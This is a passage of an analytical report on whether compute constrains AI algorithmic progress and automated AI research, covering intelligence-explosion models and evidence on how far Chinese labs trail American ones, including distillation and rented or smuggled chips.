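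OpenAI's spending suggests how much the published papers leave out. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. The other 90% paid for trial runs at different scales, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. The split is approximate because it combines press reports about OpenAI's total spending with Epoch AI's own calculations of what the final runs cost. Epoch AI says other labs show a similar pattern.

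A lab doesn't necessarily need to spend nine dollars on experiments for every dollar it spends on final training. Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns what works from the leading labs could reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost. A lab that wants to lead therefore needs more research compute than one content to follow a few months behind.

Small experiments can also mislead. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, says many improvements look good in small models and then disappoint in large ones. Conversely, Josephson says multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, seemed to offer little when researchers tested it on small models in 2019 but became important once models grew.

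Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, doubts that this is a serious obstacle. According to Josephson, Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though there are few frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is far more than most university researchers have, but well within the means of DeepSeek or Alibaba.

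### Cheap to find, expensive to use

Barnett concludes that limits on compute would do little to slow algorithmic progress, but Gundlach and colleagues warn that they could slow it substantially. Both can be right, because Barnett estimates how much compute it takes to find a method, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much the method helps in a large training run.

Both studies cover the transformer. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on one machine with eight GPUs. One of DeepSeek's H800s, at the speed it reached in training V3, could do that many operations in a little over a day. By the MIT estimate, the transformer cuts the compute needed for a large 2023 training run by a factor of 352. Researchers limited to eight H100s could still have invented the transformer, but they couldn't have trained a model large enough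 to get that reduction.

Counting innovations also ignores how much they differ in benefit. Barnett gives the transformer the same weight as a minor adjustment, so the half of his list that would still be possible under a strict compute cap could account for most of the total benefit or very little of it. That half might account for a great deal, because the transformer took little compute to develop. The Chinchilla correction is a better example of a discovery that needed compute, since later researchers traced the mistake in the 2020 formula partly to the small size of the experiments behind it.

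Barnett's conclusion about export controls therefore holds for inventing methods but less well for using them. A rival that reads about a method for free, or discovers it on modest hardware, can still gain less from it than a leader with more chips. The cost of discovering methods matters to the rival mainly when leading labs keep theirs secret, because the rival must then pay for its own experiments.

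It is less clear how much the scale effect separates American labs from Chinese ones. Gundlach and colleagues extend their trends to about 10²² operations, while training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took about 3.8 × 10²⁴, by the estimate Scher used. DeepSeek is already well past the scale at which the transformer is supposed to reduce the compute needed 352-fold. The measured effect mostly explains why universities and small companies fell behind the large labs. No public experiment has tested whether today's methods work much better at 10²⁶ operations than at 10²⁵, the comparison that matters between two large labs.

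Both countries' labs also use transformers already, so the switch from LSTMs gives neither a new advantage. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which model is used for comparison. Each larger mixture-of-experts model appears to mark further progress, at 63% a year, when compared with an LSTM, but the gain over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2, so the rate of progress is zero. A high historical rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a lab will soon find ways to do more with the chips it has.

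The effect on the race depends on what kind of improvement comes next. A new design that scales better than the transformer would make the American advantage in chips more important, even if a Chinese lab invented it. Improvements that come from better data or training tasks could favour whichever lab has the people and customers to produce them. Reinforcement learning may fall between the two, because it relies on well-designed tasks but also takes a lot of compute. Ho cites a 2025 study in which better reinforcement learning methods changed how steeply performance rose with compute, an early sign that scale could matter there too.

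## Whether compute limits AI systems that do AI research

Human researchers have found most of the methods that make AI cheaper to train, and good researchers are scarce. If AI systems could do the research themselves, research labour would become plentiful, because a lab can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow. The chips needed to test ideas would still be scarce.

AI systems that do AI research could make compute a tighter constraint. If every promising idea still needs a test on a large cluster, a thousand times as many researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips, and the lab with the most chips would pull ahead. But the extra labour might also make up for a shortage of chips. The AI systems could think longer before each experiment, design smaller experiments and catch mistakes before they waste a run. A lab with few chips could then make discoveries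 that take many chips today.

### How easily labour can replace chips

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), to measure how well one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' wages double relative to the price of compute. If labs respond by doubling their compute per researcher, σ is 1. If they more than double it, σ is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes. If they increase it by less, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so each is of limited use without more of the other.

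The constant-elasticity production function turns this into a prediction about output:

**research output = [a × compute^ρ + (1 − a) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ**

Here *a* is the weight of compute. If compute and labour both equal 1 today and each has a weight of 0.5, research output is also 1. If labour then rises 1,000-fold while compute stays fixed, output rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)², or about 266, when the inputs are close substitutes (σ = 2). When they are complements (σ = 0.5), output rises only to 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or about 2.

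| Elasticity σ | Output after labour rises 1,000-fold | Highest output that any amount of labour could reach | Gain from then doubling compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | no limit | 3% |
| 1 | 32 | no limit | 41% |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 | 73% |
| 0.71 | 5 | 6 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The last column shows how much compute limits output once labour from AI researchers is plentiful. Before the rise in labour, doubling compute would have raised output by 46% at σ = 2 and by 33% at σ = 0.5. Afterwards, it would raise output by only 3% at σ = 2, but by 100% at σ = 0.5, where compute is almost the only input still worth adding.

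### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for 2014 to 2024, giving 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over that decade. The estimate of σ is higher if labs responded more strongly by using more compute per employee.

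The baseline specification treats compute and labour as the two inputs and gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which makes them close substitutes. The alternative replaces compute with the number of frontier-scale experiments a lab could run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute, and gives σ = −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

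The answers differ because the price of an operation fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. If an operation costs half as much but a frontier run needs ten times as many, each such experiment costs five times as much. In both versions, labs shifted spending from wages to compute. Buyers treat a substitute this way when it becomes cheaper, as compute did in the baseline. In the alternative, labs spent a larger share on experiments even though these had become more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without them.

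The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they applied a single ratio to every company and year, based on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. The alternative specification therefore assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that its estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio did change. Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI in 2024, described in the last section, implies about nine times as much compute for research as for final training runs.

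The baseline result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them differently, σ fell to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1 that separates substitutes from complements. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but at 0.89 a fixed stock of chips would eventually cap progress.

In their model, an intelligence explosion is a runaway improvement in algorithms with no new chips. If σ is below 1, AI researchers can set one off only if ideas get easier to find as methods improve, and in that case human researchers could have set one off without AI. If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as the returns to research are high enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly concludes that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute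 as frontier runs grow, and that nobody knows whether they do. The answer depends mainly on how far researchers can trust small experiments to predict the results of large training runs.

### A thousand times the talent

The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) claims that a thousandfold increase in talent would make progress only 25 times faster. It describes a hypothetical lab that uses 5% of its compute to run 30 AI researchers for each human one. Each AI researcher is as good as the best human and finishes tasks 30 times as fast, so the lab has about 900 times as much labour, before counting the gain in skill.

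Their calculation starts with speed. Someone who works 30 times as fast has only a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that this would cut the amount achieved per hour of thought to 22%, so progress would be about 7 times faster instead of 30. They thought that having 30 times as many researchers would add only a factor of 3, mainly through better design and closer monitoring of experiments. Raising everyone to the level of the best adds a factor of 2.5. Finally, they took off about half because copies of one system share the same blind spots:

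**7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5 ≈ 26**

The evidence for these numbers is thin. The 22% figure extends a guess that researchers with a tenth of their compute would progress at 40% of their usual pace. That guess came from informal polls, including one in which six AI safety researchers gave a median answer of 60%. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose a lower figure because frontier work uses more compute. A separate survey of five current or former lab employees gave them a similar overall figure, 24. A third method, which multiplied the benefits of specific improvements, gave 417, which they set aside because it felt too high. Their 90% interval for the first calculation runs from 8 to 139. They have since replaced the whole model.

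Even taken at face value, a 25-fold speed-up would fit a year of algorithmic progress into about two weeks, so compute would be far from a hard limit. With equal weights in the production function, getting 25 times the output from 1,000 times the labour requires σ of about 0.96, close to the boundary of 1 between complements and substitutes. Kokotajlo and Lifland also forecast speed-ups of 250-fold for AI systems far better at research than any human and 2,000-fold for superintelligence, with no increase in training compute. They think the best human researchers are far from the limit of skill at choosing experiments.

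A 2,500-fold speed-up would require improvements in almost every part of research. In one example from Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, AI researchers would have to choose experiments 10 times better, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid bugs that would otherwise ruin half of them, and use one twenty-fifth of the compute per experiment. The paper says each of these would be a remarkable achievement.

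The AI Futures Project also applies the 25-fold figure to the US–China race, arguing that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent "barely even registers". That is reasonable once AI copies vastly outnumber human researchers, but less convincing before then. If returns to labour diminish at a steady rate, so that 1,000 times the talent gives 25 times the progress, four times the talent would still make progress about 1.9 times as fast.

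### Why the bottleneck may be weaker

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) makes the fullest case against a tight limit. It replies to researchers at Epoch AI, who had pointed out that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If σ were the same for AI research, Davidson calculates, no amount of AI labour could make progress more than about six times as fast as today. The economic estimates he cites run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which imply maximum speed-ups of roughly 2-fold to 100-fold. He thinks σ for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1.

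Davidson doubts that economic estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital apply to AI research, partly because they come from settings where the ratio of the two changed by about a factor of two, not a thousandfold or more. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster. Estimates over longer periods are closer to 1, perhaps because firms reorganise around whichever input has become plentiful. A factory might need years to do that, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise a lab in days or weeks.

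Davidson's most important argument is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of frontier models count, and that better algorithms don't increase their number because frontier models grow too. Davidson replies, as mentioned in the last section, that progress hasn't slowed even though labs can run few experiments of that size.

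This reply is good evidence against the strict version of the sceptic's position, in which labour can't replace frontier experiments at all. But labs' total compute and research staff have grown enormously over the past decade, so the record doesn't show what would happen if the stock of chips stopped growing.

Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible. He doubts that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, because they could save so much compute by stopping failed experiments early and improving every part of the software. He accepts that a sceptic could still believe in a low ceiling, and no one has observed research labour close enough to unlimited to test this.

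His ceilings also depend on giving compute and labour equal weight. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a lab minimises its costs, an input's current weight equals its share of spending. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute and other hardware account for the remaining two-thirds, the ceiling at σ = 0.83 falls from 32 to about 8, because free labour helps a lab less when most of its spending already goes to hardware.

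Finally, Davidson argues that there are several routes to superintelligence and only one has to avoid the bottleneck. For example, AI researchers might build better software around existing models. This is a fair objection to any single estimate of σ. But methods that take little compute to find may still need a lot of compute to use, as the research on transformers in the last section suggests. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of training compute and algorithmic quality. With training compute at 10, raising quality from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising quality further to 1,000 adds nothing.

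Overall, Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone will raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year. He expects compute to matter little at first and possibly a great deal later. Even within his preferred range for σ, a thousandfold rise in labour makes progress anywhere from 10 to 32 times as fast.

### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

AI that speeds up research will help produce better AI, which can speed up research further. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop could make progress accelerate with no growth in chips or human staff. In the loop, better AI raises research effort, more research effort improves algorithms, and better algorithms raise capability. Progress accelerates if each gain in capability leads to a larger one.

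The analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and uses past data to estimate how much research effort raises algorithmic efficiency and how much efficiency raises the index. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about threefold a year, so a 1% rise in effort eventually brings about a 1% rise in efficiency, which adds about 0.065 points to the index. Gaining one point therefore takes about 15% more research effort (1 ÷ 0.065), so each one-point gain must raise research effort by that much to produce the next.

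To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In a survey published for the Mythos Preview model, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Even if those 16 points accounted for the whole gain, each point would have raised productivity by about 9%. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold increase. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be strengthening.

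This conclusion depends on the numbers they chose. They used an estimate that methods improve threefold a year, but they also list Ho's guess of tenfold, which includes post-training. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the observed 9%. Even then, the threshold may still not have been reached, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and a gain in engineers' productivity raises total research effort by less, since research also needs compute. However, the average since early 2025 could hide a much stronger effect in the latest models.

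Tadepalli (2026), of the research organisation GovAI, reaches a similarly uncertain result with a different model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Tadepalli holds chips and human staff fixed and asks whether two things improve fast enough: the share of research tasks that AI can do, and how much of that work it does per unit of compute. Neither improvement is enough alone, because automating more tasks spreads the same chips over more work, and if each chip does more work, the tasks that still need people would limit the pace of research.

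Tadepalli estimates one return to research for efficiency and another for automation. The efficiency return is how many times the work done per unit of compute doubles when cumulative research doubles, estimated at 1.07 with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. The automation return is how many times the ceiling on research output doubles, where the ceiling is set by the tasks that only humans can still do. Each doubling of cumulative research shrinks the share of those tasks by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the ceiling about 11-fold, for a return of 3.45. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1, which happened in 49% of simulations that varied all the inputs. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of simulations.

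The model covers only the inference compute that runs AI researchers. A shortage of compute for experiments or training, which it leaves out, would make an explosion less likely. So chips could still limit AI research despite the 49% figure, although the figure suggests that a fixed stock of chips might supply enough AI labour for progress to accelerate.

### What the labs report about themselves

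The most direct evidence comes from the labs, which choose what to measure and publish. Anthropic reports that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Led" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says Claude isn't fully autonomous in any area it measured. The company had about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time on its busiest internal platform.

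Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges two weaknesses in such figures: there is no standard method for calculating them, and AI systems may be rating AI-generated work. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic weighted tasks by the staff time spent on them but didn't publish its ratings for individual tasks, so outsiders can't check the total.

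The rise from 1% to 26% is in the share of tasks Claude does, not in the speed of research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with much of the remaining work.

Estimates of the actual speed-up vary widely. Besides the fourfold gain, Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times, but those figures are also self-reported. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, an independent measure, the yearly rise in the best score has not quite doubled since 2023 and 2024. Growth in compute contributed to that increase,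 so the index gives little support to a fourfold acceleration from AI research alone.

In Anthropic's test of research judgement, Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025. This bears on whether labour can replace chips, because a lab that makes better decisions about what to try wastes fewer experiments. But Anthropic tested its own model, and it hasn't shown how much compute the better decisions saved.

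OpenAI has published the only figure on how automation changes a lab's use of chips. It said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, but its growth shows that AI researchers now compete with experiments for the same chips. It also suggests that, for now, AI labour is worth the compute it takes from experiments. If AI labour were plentiful and experiments were the only bottleneck, OpenAI would have little reason to move so much compute to running more AI researchers.

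### A state with many chips and a state with few

Because AI researchers run on chips, a state with more chips can run more researchers as well as more experiments. If one state has seven times as much compute as another, and both have equally good models and divide their chips in the same way, the first can run seven times as many AI researchers and experiments. In the constant-elasticity formula, multiplying both inputs by seven multiplies research output by seven, whatever the value of σ. A larger pool of human talent matters less as AI takes over the work.

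The elasticity determines whether the state with fewer chips can catch up by making its AI researchers more productive. In the earlier example, that state has compute of 1 and AI labour of 1,000, while its rival has 7 and 7,000. At σ = 2, it could draw level by making its AI researchers about 7.3 times as productive per chip. That is a large increase, but it amounts to about two years of progress at the rate of efficiency growth Tadepalli uses. At σ = 0.5, its research output could never exceed 2, however productive its AI researchers became, while its rival's would be about 14. To catch up, it would need more chips, experiments that use less compute, or the rival's discoveries.

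If software alone can sustain an acceleration in AI progress, denying chips to a rival could delay its acceleration without preventing it. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues and of Tadepalli, whether software can do this depends on how quickly research produces improvements, not on how many chips a state has. A state with few chips could therefore go through the same acceleration once its AI was good enough at research, though it would probably start later and progress more slowly. Even a short head start could then give the state with more chips a large advantage in capability. If software alone can't sustain an acceleration, rapid progress will keep requiring new chips every year, and denying them to a rival will keep slowing that rival down.

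Neither extreme value of σ has good support. Davidson's preferred range is 0.83 to 1, and the 25-fold speed-up that Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast implies a value in the same range. For these values, doubling compute raises research output by about 40% before AI labour becomes plentiful, and by 41% to 73% after a thousandfold rise in labour. So even on the estimates of people who take a software explosion seriously, extra chips would be at least as valuable after research is automated as before.

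## Whether Chinese labs' results have followed their chip supply

China has perhaps a tenth of the compute of the United States, yet its best models have trailed American ones by months. That gap looks too small if compute limits progress as much as advocates of the compute constraint claim. US export controls offer a rough test, because since October 2022 they have limited the chips that Chinese labs can buy without restricting American labs.

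The export controls have serious flaws as an experiment on how chip supply affects results. Nobody knows how many chips the Chinese labs have, since companies smuggle some into China and rent others abroad. No comparable group of Chinese labs was exempt from the controls. Everyone also measures the Chinese labs against the American frontier, which has been advancing too.

The gap is also less puzzling if effective compute is growing quickly. Under the lag formula given earlier, a leader with ten times the compute and the same methods is 11 months ahead if effective compute grows 13.6-fold a year, or 23 months ahead if it grows 3.4-fold. With seven times the compute, the lags are 9 and 19 months. A measured lag of six to eight months therefore needs little extra explanation at the faster rate but a lot at the slower one.

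### How far behind Chinese models are

Every frontier model since 2023, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, found a similar lag in April 2026. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks on DeepSeek V4 Pro and compared the results with those of other models, using a method that examiners developed for comparing students:

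**chance that a model solves a task = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))**

CAISI estimated the models' capabilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fitted all the results. On its scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 13 times as high. If V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

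DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. Much of the difference between these results and CAISI's comes from the choice of tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and keeps private, the scores were 44% and 78%. CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls, but it committed to its tests in advance.

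Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found the same pattern. His analysis, reported in Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, put Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. He thinks Chinese labs may be tailoring their models to the public tests, possibly without meaning to.

The lag seems to have shrunk in the first half of 2026. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its skill at cyber attacks similar to that of a four-month-old model. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than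 Before*.

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones differ partly because they calculate the lag differently. Labs release models every few months, so a Chinese model rarely scores exactly the same as an earlier American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that comparing it with the nearest American model above or below gives a lag that is too long or too short, and that fitting smooth trend lines is safer. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, had trailed by four months and 8 index points since January 2026. At the index's recent rise of about 16 points a year, 8 points would take six months.

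Percentage gaps are even harder to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October that the best Chinese model was only 3% behind on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from 9% in May. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. When both models get most questions right, a small gap in scores can hide a large gap on difficult work. For example, Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) ("Chinese models cut the distance to the US to a historic low") reports that GLM-5.2 scored 81 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 85 on a test of command-line work, but they scored 13 and 26 on long programming projects.

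Reports from autumn 2026 suggest that the gap is widening again, though the evidence is thinner. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matched the best closed American models of six to seven months earlier on cyber tests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projects that the lag could reach up to nine months if Chinese labs can no longer learn from American models. It also cites an index by the research firm Artificial Analysis, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. This gap can't be compared with the one in June, when the best American model was about 17% ahead of GLM-5.2 on the firm's tests, because Artificial Analysis has since changed its method.

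| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models, average | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, average | 4 months |
| Tveit Ihle, in Hindustan Times | Before June 2026 | Chinese and American models, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
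| Tveit Ihle, in Hindustan Times | Before June 2026 | Chinese and American models, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6, cyber | 4 months |
| UK AISI, in NDTV | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with earlier closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
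| Tom's Hardware | Late 2026 | Chinese and Western models, projection | up to 9 months |

Most of these results fit a lag of about six to eight months. The lower figures come mainly from public tests, which labs can prepare for.

### Chips on a few large runs

Chinese labs might have kept up by putting most of their chips into a few training runs. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute suggest that, through 2025, they didn't do this.

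| Model | Developer | Released | Training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

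CAISI (2025) judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out. Its training used about a sixteenth of the compute estimated for GPT-5, and a fifth of what OpenAI had used for GPT-4 more than two years earlier.

A well-supplied Chinese lab could probably have managed a much larger training run. At the speed DeepSeek's chips reached in training V3, 100,000 of them could complete the estimated computation for GPT-5's training in about 20 days. The labs' smaller runs suggest that the shortage affects their other uses of chips, including experiments, failed attempts and serving customers. Alternatively, the labs' chips may be in clusters too scattered to combine.

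Each lab seems to put training ahead of customers. According to Hindustan Times, DeepSeek has restricted its chatbot since mid-November 2026, for example by limiting the length of documents it will read, and people familiar with the matter told reporters that the company was moving compute to training. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions shortly after it released Kimi K3 in July. Such choices keep a lab's best model close to the frontier while its service gets worse, so its lag behind the frontier understates its compute shortage.

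### Getting more from each operation

Chinese labs get better results than the size of their training runs would suggest. GPT-5 was trained with about 16 times the compute of Kimi K2 Thinking, which should add about 18 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the rate Cunningham and colleagues used, but it led by only 5. To make up the other 13 points, Moonshot would have needed to use its compute about seven times as efficiently as OpenAI. Kimi came out three months later. If methods become three to ten times as efficient each year, that delay accounts for a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 and leaves a factor of four to six unexplained.

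The comparison depends on a speculative figure for GPT-5, and the advantage looks smaller against a different American model. OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with slightly more compute than Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking. gpt-oss-120b scored about 5 points lower, which gives Moonshot an advantage of roughly two and a half times before allowing for the three months between the releases. The two scores' margins of error overlap slightly.

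Prices also suggest a modest advantage for V4 Pro. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model chosen for its similar ability and price. V4 Pro cost less on five of the seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Prices include profit margins and depend on the chips a company can get, so they are only a rough guide to the quality of its methods.

Some claims of efficiency confuse running a model with training it. Hindustan Times' *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy* (2025), an opinion article, argues that Zhipu's success under American sanctions proves that export restrictions are counterproductive, and notes that its GLM-4.5 model runs on only eight Nvidia H20 chips. Eight chips are enough to run one copy of the model, but training it took about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations by Epoch AI's estimate, which would take eight of DeepSeek's much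 faster H800s about 45 years.

Zhipu has since said that a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If independent tests confirm this, it would be good evidence of an efficiency gain, unless the company got the result by training on a larger model's answers.

### Learning from American models

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, could explain some of Chinese labs' apparent efficiency advantage. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That is nearly 250 times the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to triple a small model's score on a mathematics test. But the total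 would be split among several companies, and many of the exchanges may be useless for training.

OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. Both American companies compete with the labs they accuse. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, and told China's *National Business Daily* in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic and OpenAI have made their own harder to use. Both accounts could be true if K3's main gains came from its design and Moonshot distilled other companies' models for the rest.

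Public documents also suggest that the practice is common. Reuters journalists concluded from more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements that Chinese models learn from the answers of ChatGPT and other American models, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026) ("US restrictions and OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences have slowed AI model development in China").

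Kimi K3's uneven results have raised suspicion too. In July it topped a widely followed coding leaderboard within hours of its launch. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the latest frontier models at cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. A model trained on another's answers may become good at the kinds of task those answers cover and stay weak at others. Preparing for public tests would produce the same pattern, though, so the results can't show which happened.

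A better clue comes from people familiar with Zhipu and Moonshot, who told Reuters that American companies' defences against distillation had slowed both labs. If the two had relied only on their own methods, losing access to American models' answers should have had little effect on them. The sources are anonymous, and nobody has published a measurement of how much distillation adds to a Chinese flagship model.

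### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese labs also have more compute than the controls were meant to allow. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access to chips abroad provides nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips a further fifth, according to Hindustan Times. Without these two sources, Chinese companies would have about 55% of the compute they have now. Under the lag formula, losing them would add about three months to the lag at the faster rate of growth and six at the slower one. These channels could explain a good part of why the gap is small.

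Rented chips matter even more for advanced models, because they sit in large clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that rented compute is about a fifth of China's total but a third of what Chinese labs can use to train frontier models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. It also cites an analysis by former OpenAI employee Will DePue, who found signs that six leading models from four Chinese labs had used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which those labs can only rent or smuggle.

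The biggest sites are in Johor, in southern Malaysia. By ChinaTalk's count, data centres in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam, with tenants that are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Chinese labs' lag behind the frontier seems to have shrunk during the first half of that period, as one would expect if results follow chips. But American labs added compute even faster, so the ratio of Chinese to American compute probably didn't improve. The extra chips may still have helped Chinese labs, for example by making larger runs possible, and distillation explains some of the rest of the narrowing.

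Chips are also smuggled on a large scale. Chinese companies have built several large clusters in China with smuggled hardware, including Blackwell chips, though industry insiders say these clusters fall far short of what training requires, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. American authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track its chips' locations, which should make smuggling harder.

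### The rule of November 2026

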